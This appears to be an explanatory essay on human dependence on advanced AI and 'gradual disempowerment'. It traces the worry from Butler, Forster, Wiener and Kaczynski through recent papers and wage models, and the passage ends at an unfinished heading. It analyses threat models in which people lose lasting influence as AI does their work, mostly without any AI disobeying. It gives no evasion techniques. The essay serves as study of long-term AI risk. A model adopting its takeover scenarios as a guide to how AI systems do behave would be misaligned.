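# Human dependence on advanced AI and whether people stay relevant in the long run

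## What dependence on AI means, and where the worry comes from

People, firms or states depend on artificial intelligence when they could not give it up without serious harm. The worry about such dependence is older than computers. People usually worry that machines will take on more and more work because they do it better or more cheaply, and that people will stop doing that work and in time forget how. Eventually people would be unable to manage without the machines or understand what the machines do, and what people do or want would have very little effect on what happens. Economists, historians, psychologists and AI researchers have each examined part of this argument, often using the same terms for different things, so the terms need defining first.

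### Reliance, dependence and the cost of stopping

People, firms and societies rely on a system when they use it for a task they could still do without it, with a tolerable loss. They depend on it when giving it up would cause a greater loss than they could bear. The exit cost is what they would lose by giving up the system.

Usage figures alone don't show how much people depend on AI, because dependence also turns on what happens when the AI is unavailable. For example, two drivers in the same city might use satellite navigation every day. One drove a taxi there for twenty years before she bought the device, and the other moved in last spring and has followed the spoken directions ever since. They normally take the same routes and arrive at the same times. If the signal fails, the taxi driver loses a few minutes in a jam that the device would have steered her around, while the newcomer has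 to stop and ask the way. If he delivers parcels for a living, he may lose the day's pay, and after a week of this, his job. She relies on the device and he depends on it, but the difference can't be seen in their driving while the device works.

Exit costs can also rise while a person's abilities stay the same. Suppose the taxi driver's employer starts to plan every shift on the assumption that all drivers avoid all jams. Her few lost minutes now mean a missed booking, and she has moved some way towards dependence with her knowledge of the streets intact. A firm is in a similar position when all its rivals use AI: it may know perfectly well how to do the work by hand, and go bankrupt doing it. If every firm stopped at once, the cost to each might be much smaller. (Where "more than one can bear" begins is a judgement, of course. Hunger is over the line and a return to paper forms is not,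 and people will disagree about much of what lies between.)

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. The newcomer is an example of the second kind, since he never learned the streets.

### Whose dependence, and on what

Economic dependence means needing AI, or its owners, for one's income and goods. Technological dependence means being unable to build, understand, repair or replace the technology one lives by. An engineer who earns her whole salary from an AI company but could rebuild its systems from scratch is only economically dependent. A town that grows its own food but runs its water supply on software that nobody there understands is only technologically dependent. As individuals, nearly all of us are technologically dependent, since no one can make a telephone alone. For groups, the question is whether any set of people has both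 the knowledge and the means to build the technology. A country might have enough engineers but lack compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on.

Dependence can be mutual, as when a baker needs electricity and an electrician needs bread. Each then has leverage, meaning influence that comes from others needing one's work, taxes or consent. When only one party needs the other, only the party that is needed has leverage. A strike puts pressure on an employer because output falls without the workers. If the plant runs just as well without them, the employer loses nothing.

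"Falling behind" and "decline" are also often confused. Falling behind means losing ground relative to another party, possibly while improving in absolute terms. Decline means an absolute loss of income, population, ability or self-rule. If two countries start out equally rich, and one grows at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, after seventy years the slower one is about twice as rich as it was and the faster one about thirty times as rich. The slower country has fallen far behind but has not declined. The gap harms it only if something else happens, such as the richer country starting to buy up its land.

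Human relevance, finally, is the degree to which what people do and want still affects what happens, whether or not they are well off. Badly paid dockers who can close a port are relevant, while a rich child king whose regents decide everything is not. A person can also matter without any leverage, because others care about her or because the law gives her a vote, but her influence then lasts only as long as the care or the law. Because people can matter without leverage, relevance is hard to judge from economic statistics. Even the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, reflects leverage more than comfort. People could in principle lose their say bit by bit while living better than ever, which is the fear behind the recent phrase "gradual disempowerment".

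### Butler, Forster and Wiener

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, expressed the worry early and half-jokingly. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by human use as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Mankind, he wrote, would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought people would probably be better off as domestic animals than in their present wild state, since the machines would have every reason to look after them.

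Butler's reason was mutual dependence. Machines needed people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them, and they would stay "entirely dependent upon man" for their survival as a kind until they could reproduce by themselves. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, but thought they were a long way from doing it without people. In the terms above, he saw that human leverage rested on one job, making machines, and that people had an interest in automating it.

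Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. If readers objected that this was impossible, he wrote, then their servitude had already begun. This argument proves less than he claimed. That Victorian society could not scrap its machines shows that they would have been very hard to give up. It does not show that the machines, or anyone else, had taken over people's decisions, which plainly had not happened by 1863. People can depend wholly on a thing and still control it. Much of the later writing makes the same jump from "we cannot do without it" to "it rules us", but the second claim needs its own evidence.

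Butler said this letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel added a country whose people had followed the letter's advice and destroyed their more advanced machines, fearing what these might become. Butler thus imagined that a society might really give up advanced machines and suffer for it.

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a machine they can no longer give up. They live underground, each alone in a small room, and a single worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Their bodies weakened first. When a passenger drops his book on the way to an air-ship, he does not pick it up, because in the rooms the floor lifts dropped things, and he feels his arm to find out how his muscles have failed him. The authorities kill infants who promise to be strong. People have also stopped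 understanding the Machine. The original designers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion of them, but the better a man knew his own duties, the less he knew of his neighbour's, until nobody in the world "understood the monster as a whole".

Forster was most original in showing how people lose the ability to leave. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, and hardly anyone objects, because visiting the surface has come to seem pointless and slightly vulgar. Then small faults appear. Gasping sounds interrupt the music and the bath water stinks, and people complain bitterly, get used to it and forget. Eventually the apparatus that mends everything else needs mending too. When the Machine finally stops, people die in the dark in their thousands, pressing buttons. Nobody chose to make leaving impossible, but it became impossible through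 a series of steps that each looked like tidying up.

Forster's story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, and he chose conditions that make collapse more likely. He gave the whole planet one Machine, with no spare and apparently no serious failure until the last. Real systems fail often and in part, and each failure gives people some practice at coping and some reason to keep a backup. But Forster did separate two losses that Butler had left together. His characters lose the ability to do things themselves, and they also lose the ability to repair the Machine that does things for them. He also addressed mutual dependence through his rebel, Kuno, who compares people to blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries and adds that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

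Half a century later, there were learning machines for Norbert Wiener to discuss. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He opened *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by attacking the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. By then, some checkers programs adjusted their own strategy by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that with such methods, designers and operators no longer understand many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

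Wiener's main point was that people may not understand a machine in time, even if they can in principle understand anything they build. A machine that works faster than its operators can think may finish the job before they see what is wrong with it, so even correct criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but gets no signals from them about where his limbs are, and so falls over. Similarly, operators with a working off switch still need to know when to use it. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

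This requires only that a machine be faster than people, not cleverer. Wiener had another argument about cleverer machines, based on slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient but cannot fully have both. A learned Greek slave, for example, must often have steered his less intelligent Roman master. Formally owning a machine is therefore weak evidence that its owner remains relevant. Wiener was writing more about control than dependence, since his factory owner could have stopped the line at little cost had he known he needed to.

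### Drift, competition and enfeeblement

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, wrote the passage that brought these ideas together. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was very optimistic about machines, quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was troubled when he read it there, and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He reprinted it in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), where he called Kaczynski's acts murderous but conceded that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

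Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. (The closest term today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, economically valuable work that people can do, though definitions vary.) Either the machines would then make their own decisions or some people would keep control of them. In the first case, he expected people to hand over decisions one at a time because the machines' decisions brought better results, without a machine revolt or a deliberate surrender. Society would also grow more complex, until people could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then they could not switch the machines off, since "turning them off would amount to suicide".

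This argument combines Wiener's point about lost understanding with Butler's point about how hard it becomes to give machines up. The steps in between are at least plausible, because each handover is sensible for whoever makes it. The weak point is the claim that people would hand over all their decisions. They may let machines make more of them because the results are better, but it takes a further argument to show that people would keep none, not even the choice of which decisions to hand over.

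In Kaczynski's other scenario, a small elite controls the large systems, and everyone else is superfluous because nobody needs their work. He thought that a ruthless elite might kill the rest, and that a humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep them fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, as domestic animals. Butler had made the same comparison with horses and dogs, but his owners were machines and Kaczynski's are human. This is the clearest early description of people becoming comfortable and irrelevant while machines do exactly what their owners tell them.

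Joy also quoted Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, who reached a bleaker conclusion from a different argument. Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America's marsupials. After a land bridge rose at Panama and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals with only slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing wiped out almost all of the marsupials in only a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive prices beyond what humans could pay.

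Unlike the other arguments here, this one doesn't involve dependence. Moravec's people might have kept every skill they ever had. They starve because others outbid them for land and fuel, which is how falling behind can turn into decline. Moravec himself pointed out that the comparison with marsupials is flawed, because marsupials had no government and people can levy taxes. He thought that taxes on robot labour could keep humanity "in high style", perhaps for a long while, though he expected the robots to succeed us in the end. How long the taxes could last seems to depend on whether the taxpayers still needed the tax collectors or wanted to obey them.

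Joy thought people could decline to take this course, and he recommended giving up the most dangerous lines of research. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. The precedent is real but not very close, because hardly anybody's living depended on germ weapons, which made them easy to give up. Joy partly acknowledged the difficulty when he observed that the newer technologies, including robotics, do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have meant this as reassurance, but Forster's characters had also got used to the way they lived.

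In the 2020s the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used the term "enfeeblement" for the state of people who have delegated so many important tasks to machines that they can no longer run their own affairs. Earlier writers had offered prophecy or satire, but Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave other researchers a guide to analysing how AI might threaten humanity's existence, including speculative long-term dangers. A year later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted such dangers into four categories. They attributed dependence largely to competition, which gives corporations incentives to automate human labour and could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. Kaczynski had been vague about why people would drift into dependence, and competition supplies a motive, since a firm may hand work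 to a machine simply because its rivals have. The term "enfeeblement" is less useful because it covers both the loss of skill and the loss of self-rule, and Kaczynski's well-kept hobbyists show that people could lose one without the other.

None of these writers had much evidence, and most did not claim to, but their arguments depend on three questions of fact. Will people still be needed, whether for ordinary work or for human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, which buyers value partly because a person provides them? Will people remain able to do, check and repair the things AI does for them? And if they came to regret depending on AI, could they stop without suffering more harm than they could bear?

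## The argument from dependence, premise by premise

Butler, Forster and Kaczynski each left out steps. Economists and AI researchers have since filled in most of them, and their work together yields an argument with five premises:

1. AI will do most productive work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Competition punishes those who refuse it.
3. Reliance removes the practice and training that keep people able.
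4. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them.
5. Past some point the exit cost is too high to pay.

The conclusion is that people lose their influence over what happens, and lose it for good.

The premises about cheap machine labour and competition explain why people would hand over their work. The premise about need explains why they would then lose influence, and the premises about skill and the difficulty of exit explain why they could not regain it. Someone who thinks people will keep their skills can still expect people to lose influence, but has less reason to expect the loss to last. None of the premises requires an AI system to disobey anyone.

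### Whether AI will do most of the work

The best support for the first premise is how fast AI has improved at ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the best models will complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. The models improved broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few kinds of task. This makes it harder for a displaced worker to move to a similar job, because AI is getting better at those jobs too.

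These figures cover only text tasks that language models can attempt, so they don't measure physical work such as plumbing. The projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is a lower standard than doing it better than a person. But the measurements stop about a year before October 2026, and current models are probably stronger.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, who expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their work by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. American workers expected 28 percent. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but their work is unusually easy to automate and they have a stake in the technology's success.

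Forecasts for all work, not just office work, vary widely with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI researchers gave dates for two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions require feasibility, not adoption, and exclude tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey question did not include that requirement.

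AI Impacts has since published a later round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers put a 50 percent chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. The matching date for all occupations was 2098. The 56-year gap is very hard to make sense of, since an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, and the survey team said it could not fully explain it. Only about 10 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

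A single median year is therefore a poor guide. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers about tasks and occupations from earlier survey data, and gives a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Someone planning a pension could reasonably conclude that it might happen in their lifetime.

The strongest objection is that AI could become able to do the work without taking it over. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, conducted for a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and others. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that could complete years of research in days. Even in that case, they expected the share of American adults working or seeking work to fall only from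 61.9 to 59.3 percent by 2030. People might also keep jobs that machines do better, which is a question for models of wages.

The reply is that 2030 is too soon to judge, and that workers displaced in the past had other work to move to. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argued that industrial machines took over manual tasks that people were never especially good at, so displaced workers could move up to tasks that needed thought. If AI takes those tasks as well, workers may have nothing left to move up to. The premise seems likely to hold for routine text work within a decade or so, but it remains uncertain for other work, especially physical work.

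### Whether anyone could refuse

The second premise implies that firms that decline to use AI would be at a disadvantage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that give AI substantial control. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and take safety precautions for human workers, but not for software. States face similar pressure from other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, argued that a modern military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would in effect have to rely on automated defences.

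But societies have before now turned down technologies that were both useful and dangerous. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, listed limits on nuclear technology, space weapons, the bioengineering of humans and eugenics, and proposed adding to the list AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Some of the technologies already limited would have given an advantage to whoever went ahead, but governments held back anyway.

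But AI is harder to refuse than most things on that list, because almost every employer is a potential customer. Hendrycks and colleagues added that armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Aguirre's answer to the verification problem was that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could count them and cap the computing that anyone uses. That looks like a workable way to enforce an agreement, but governments would have to reach one first, and he conceded that the political will was missing.

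Competition may force a firm to use AI without forcing it to give up control. I find this narrower objection more damaging to the premise than Aguirre's.

Competition probably forces nearly everyone to use AI once it works well, but it forces only some of them to stop deciding. A haulage company, for example, has to buy lorries but still decides where they go. Human control puts a firm at a disadvantage only where people decide noticeably worse than AI or, as Wiener feared, too slowly. A pause for human approval may be disastrous in share trading or missile defence, but a week of argument over where to build a hospital does little harm.

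### Why people might stop learning

Carvalho explained the third premise with programming contests. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant, and its 2023 successor beat 85 percent of contestants. A school student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If her whole year group learns less, the same program might beat 95 percent of them without improving, a figure he chose for illustration. Firms then use the program more, it improves with use, and the next year group has even less reason to learn.

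He described three ways in which the damage could spread:

- Practice at one task helps with others. Senior biologists began at the laboratory bench and historians in the archive, and an economist who never had to construct a proof may later fail to see which problems are worth solving.
- People learn from classmates, colleagues and neighbours, so those who skip a skill also hold back people around them.
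- Habits such as punctuality and patience come partly from role models, and a neighbourhood where many adults have lost their jobs has fewer of them.

One odd consequence is that AI could reach "human level" sooner because the human level had dropped.

Kulveit and colleagues added the idea of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, and put the money into AI instead. This makes replacement by machines more likely and more necessary. People can therefore start to lose a skill before machines are good at it, and could lose one they still need if the forecast is wrong.

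Hiring shows hints of this. NDTV reported that the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen sharply as AI agents take on more work. The senior staff of fifteen years from now can only come from today's juniors. But this is one very unusual company, and 95 percent of its staff expected its headcount to grow within a year.

The main objection is that people usually redirect their learning when machines take over a task. Employment also differs from a contest with one winner, because an employer who wants more software may still hire a programmer who is worse than the AI, particularly one who knows how to direct it. Carvalho himself cited considerable evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, diagnostic medicine and software development. Students have more reason to learn a skill when AI makes it more valuable.

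Carvalho would presumably reply that people learn to direct and check AI by first doing the work themselves. If so, students who go straight to supervising AI will be bad at it. Experiments on people who lose their AI help are directly relevant here. The reasoning about incentives is sound enough to expect some loss of skill. But the general collapse in human productivity that Carvalho explored, which he called a tail risk, would require all his feedback loops to be strong at once.

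### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues built their case around the fourth premise. They made six claims:

- Economies, governments and other large systems respond to human action and at present give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
- People keep the systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
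- If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
- Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
- The systems affect one another, so that a company can turn wealth into favourable laws and the laws into more wealth.
- If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

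The argument depends most on the second claim. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Oil states, which can live on oil revenue instead of taxes, partly show what happens without that need. Similarly, firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work.

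Carvalho reached a similar view by considering the rich. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes would have stopped production. He imagined a family that converts its car factory to make household robots. The robots grow the family's food, cook its meals and make its clothes. The family now sells nothing and employs nobody, so the state has no sales, wages or profits to tax, and the family has no material interest in its former workers' health.

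Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or state payments, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. Measured growth is high, but most of it goes to computing for purposes that have little to do with human wants. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, as Moravec feared, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. In a state under relative disempowerment, people still vote, but officials follow advice that nobody can check. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance to be managed.

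It is not obvious, though, that people do well because others need them. Slaveholders needed their slaves, and feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, in an economy Carvalho describes as a system of coerced labour. The ability to withhold their work and survive is what helps people, and it depends on law and organisation as much as on need. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, even though nobody needs their work.

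The premise is only that decent treatment has depended partly on being needed, and need may have been necessary even if it wasn't enough. Pensioners live among voters who expect to grow old, in countries whose wealth has so far come from workers. Nobody has observed a society that had no use for almost all of its members but still looked after them for a century. Kulveit and colleagues said that the unintended kind of influence is hard to appreciate because we have never seen its absence. That is true, but it also means there is no direct evidence for their central claim.

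An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and share out the money. Proponents of the argument reply that this shifts the problem to people's relationship with the state, because people who live on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the government, and the government has gained leverage over them.

### When leaving costs too much

Hendrycks and colleagues described "self-reinforcing dependence", in which AI systems begin by writing emails, go on to run projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. As these systems set the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would deprive them of their livelihoods.

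An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A firm earns 100 a year in fees for keeping other companies' books. In year 0, it and all its rivals hand the bookkeeping to AI. Its staff stop practising and it trains no replacements, so the amount of work it could do by hand falls by 4 percent a year. The AI keeps improving, and competition lowers the price of bookkeeping by 7 percent a year. With AI, the firm handles enough extra work to keep earning 100. If it gave up AI in year *t*, its yearly fees would fall to 100 × 0.96^*t* × 0.93^*t*. It needs 60 a year to cover its rent, debts and wages, so it cannot bear an exit cost (the yearly fees lost by giving up AI) above 40.

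| Year | Work it could do by hand | Price per unit of work | Fees without AI | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 86 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 85 | 75 | 64 | 36 |
| 5 | 82 | 70 | 57 | 43 |
| 10 | 66 | 48 | 32 | 68 |

In year 2 the firm could still go back to working without AI, but it would lose a fifth of its income. In year 10 it would lose two thirds and close. It passed the point of no return between years 4 and 5, but its accounts didn't show this because its income was 100 in both years. The firm is also no richer than when it started, because using AI only prevents a loss that its rivals' use of AI created.

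Even with its staff in full practice, the firm would have failed, because at year 10 prices it would take in only 48. If all the firms stopped together and prices returned to their old level, it would take in 66 and survive. So at these rates, people can still leave together long after any one of them has lost the ability to leave alone. If skills lapsed by 6 percent a year instead of 4, leaving together would also become impossible, in year 9. Humanity as a whole has no rival to undercut it, so how hard it would be to leave depends mainly on how much skill people have lost, how much they have built that only AI can run, and whether they can agree to stop at the same time.

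Even if people can't practically give up AI, the conclusion doesn't follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. The paper points out that delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, the bookkeeping firm in year 10 cannot do without AI, but it may be able to change supplier quickly.

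How much that helps depends on the suppliers. Carvalho warned that once a firm has cut its workforce and reorganised around AI, a few leading AI companies could act together to raise their prices and take most of the gains. He accepted that cheap AI that anyone can run would weaken their power to do this. Changing supplier also requires someone who can judge which system is better, and if people can rely only on another AI system for that judgement, being able to choose may not help them much.

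### Farms, power grids and vaccines

The premises about competition, skill and difficulty of exit also fit modern farming. Competition drove out farmers who refused machinery, most families in rich countries lost the skill to feed themselves within a few generations, and giving up modern farming would cause famine. Yet hardly anyone thinks people have lost control of their future to farm machinery, so these premises alone don't seem enough to show that people would lose control to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compared future AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison rather weakens their argument, because people run the grid.

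Vaccines are more like the bookkeeping firm. If a country gave up measles vaccination after fifty years, the disease would return to a population with little natural immunity, and for a time the outbreaks might be worse than before vaccination began. Stopping has become more dangerous, but the dependence is still harmless. Such dependence can also end, as it did when countries eradicated smallpox and stopped routine vaccination against it.

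These cases are harmless mainly because each technology does only one kind of thing. Families who left farming kept their leverage because they moved into factories and offices, where other people, including farmers, needed their work. Enough specialists still understand crops, electrical transformers and vaccines to repair or replace what fails, and people still decide how these technologies are used.

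AI would differ from earlier technologies if it could also do the jobs that displaced people move into, and if people came to use it for deciding, checking and repairing, including decisions about AI. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the calculator, which did the arithmetic but left people to work out when arithmetic would help. An AI that could only do bookkeeping would be like the tractor, because the people it displaced could move to other work. Competition, lost skill and difficulty in going back are ordinary features of successful technology, so the alarming conclusion depends on how general AI becomes and on whether people keep their influence once others no longer need their work.

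### Normal technology, obedient AI and what AI needs from people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be so different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed almost everything. They argue that new methods spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can change. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, with more and more human work consisting of directing and supervising it. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and they think companies often have commercial reasons to be careful. They give the example of self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind.

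This is a strong reply to anyone who expects sudden mass displacement, and the economists' modest forecasts for 2030 are consistent with it. It is a weaker reply to the argument for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on speed. Forty years gives governments time to adapt, but in that time everyone who remembers doing the work without AI may also retire. The expectation that people will supervise AI assumes that they stay good at it and that firms keep finding them worth paying. If AI becomes the better and cheaper supervisor, slow change would still end in disempowerment. Much of the disagreement is about whether supervision will remain a human job or will eventually be automated too.

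Another reply is that AI which reliably does what people want would serve them whether or not it needed them. Kulveit and colleagues answered that each system could follow its instructions perfectly while society as a whole drifts away from what people want, because the instructions come from firms seeking profit and states seeking advantage. An obedient AI, for example, makes an army more loyal to whoever commands it. Carvalho raised the same worry by asking who controls those who control the AI.

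That answer works well if AI obeys its owners, but less well if it looks after each person's interests. Such a system could warn its user that she was giving up something she would miss, and help her organise with others who felt the same. People might then coordinate better than they ever have. Whether they get this kind of AI depends on who pays for it and on what terms, so the reply describes a real possibility but gives little reason to expect it.

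Finally, AI depends on people, as Butler's machines did. People mine the metals, build the chips, repair the power lines and guard the data centres. For now this gives them leverage, which is why Aguirre thinks governments could still limit AI through the chip supply. But only some people have this leverage. A redundant accountant in another country could not hold up production as a chip engineer could, and would have to rely on the engineer or a government to act on their behalf. The leverage would also shrink as robots took over physical work, including chip-making.

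### Whether losing influence would be bad

If people permanently lose their influence and also go hungry, that is clearly bad. It is harder to show that relative disempowerment is bad, because people might still live well. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, since humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it had chosen.

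The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more cheerful view in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything and people have also settled their political problems. Besides making jobs redundant, machines might raise children better than parents do, and a drug might replace exercise, so much of what people do in their free time would also lose its practical point. Bostrom takes the threat of emptiness seriously but thinks life could still be extremely good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experience, and could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out help, such as climbing a mountain on foot, and take on purposes that come from friendships and traditions.

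Bostrom's account of pleasure and purpose answers the fear that people whom nobody needs must lead worthless lives, and answers it well. It is less helpful with the fear of being powerless, because he assumes at the outset that the politics have gone well. If that changed, people without influence could do nothing about it. One can therefore accept his whole account and still want people to keep some leverage as insurance. Those who value self-rule for its own sake will object even if people are always treated well.

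## What economic models say about wages once machines can do all work

People might go on working even if machines could do every job, and economists have begun to model what that work would pay. Discussions often mix up three claims: that labour's share of income falls towards zero, that wages fall, and that wages fall below subsistence, so that a full-time worker could not buy enough to live on.

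Wages can rise even as the labour share of output falls sharply. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. Machines then raise output tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If every worker's wage rises by half, total wages reach 90, but the labour share drops from 60 percent to 9 percent. The table adds two outcomes that are worse for workers, on the assumption that keeping them all alive costs 10 a year.

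| | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Cost of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 |
| Wages rise by half | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 10 |
| Wages halve | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 10 |
| Wages fall below subsistence | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 10 |

The labour share collapses in all three scenarios, so workers can't tell from that collapse alone whether their wages will rise or fall.

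### Paying people what it would cost to replace them

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens to wages under two assumptions. For every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does, and the total amount of compute grows without limit. (For physical work, "compute" includes the energy to run the machinery.) The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

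*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute that goes into it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one person. If matching an accountant for an hour takes 5 units, then 10 units of compute add two accountant-hours. Restrepo applies this even to jobs that seem to need a human touch. He thinks an AI therapist with world-class skill and unlimited patience could make up for not being human, though it might take so much compute that nobody would bother.

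He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep growing for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, and national security. Supplementary work is everything the economy can grow without, such as crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, perhaps academic economics.

In the model, computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. The supply of people is fixed, so if only people did some essential job, that job would hold back the whole economy and its price would rise until it became profitable to use computers for it. Supplementary work can be left entirely to people because its price never rises that high.

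After that point, total output comes to

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*) + *N*

Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute yields. *C* is the compute it would take to replace the people whose jobs computers also do, and *N* is what people produce in jobs that only people do. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other, so each is more useful when there is more of the other, but after AGI they only add together. A person whose job computers also do earns *A* times the compute needed to replace her in the most demanding job she can do. People in jobs that only people do earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would automate the work.

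Suppose an economy has 100 workers and no human-only jobs. Each worker can be replaced by 5 units of compute, and each unit produces 10 in output. With 500 units of compute, output is 10 × (500 + 500) = 10,000, and wages total 5,000, or half. If compute grows to 49,500 units, output rises to 500,000, but wages still total 5,000, now 1 percent. Every worker earns 50 in both cases, but a general strike would cut output by half in the smaller economy and by only 1 percent in the larger one. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of leverage.

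Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023, and that they might one day reach 10^54. On these figures, all the computers of 2023 together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This suggests that the labour share was then a long way from approaching zero, but the comparison is only a rough guide because good software may need far less computing than a brain does.

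### Do workers gain or lose?

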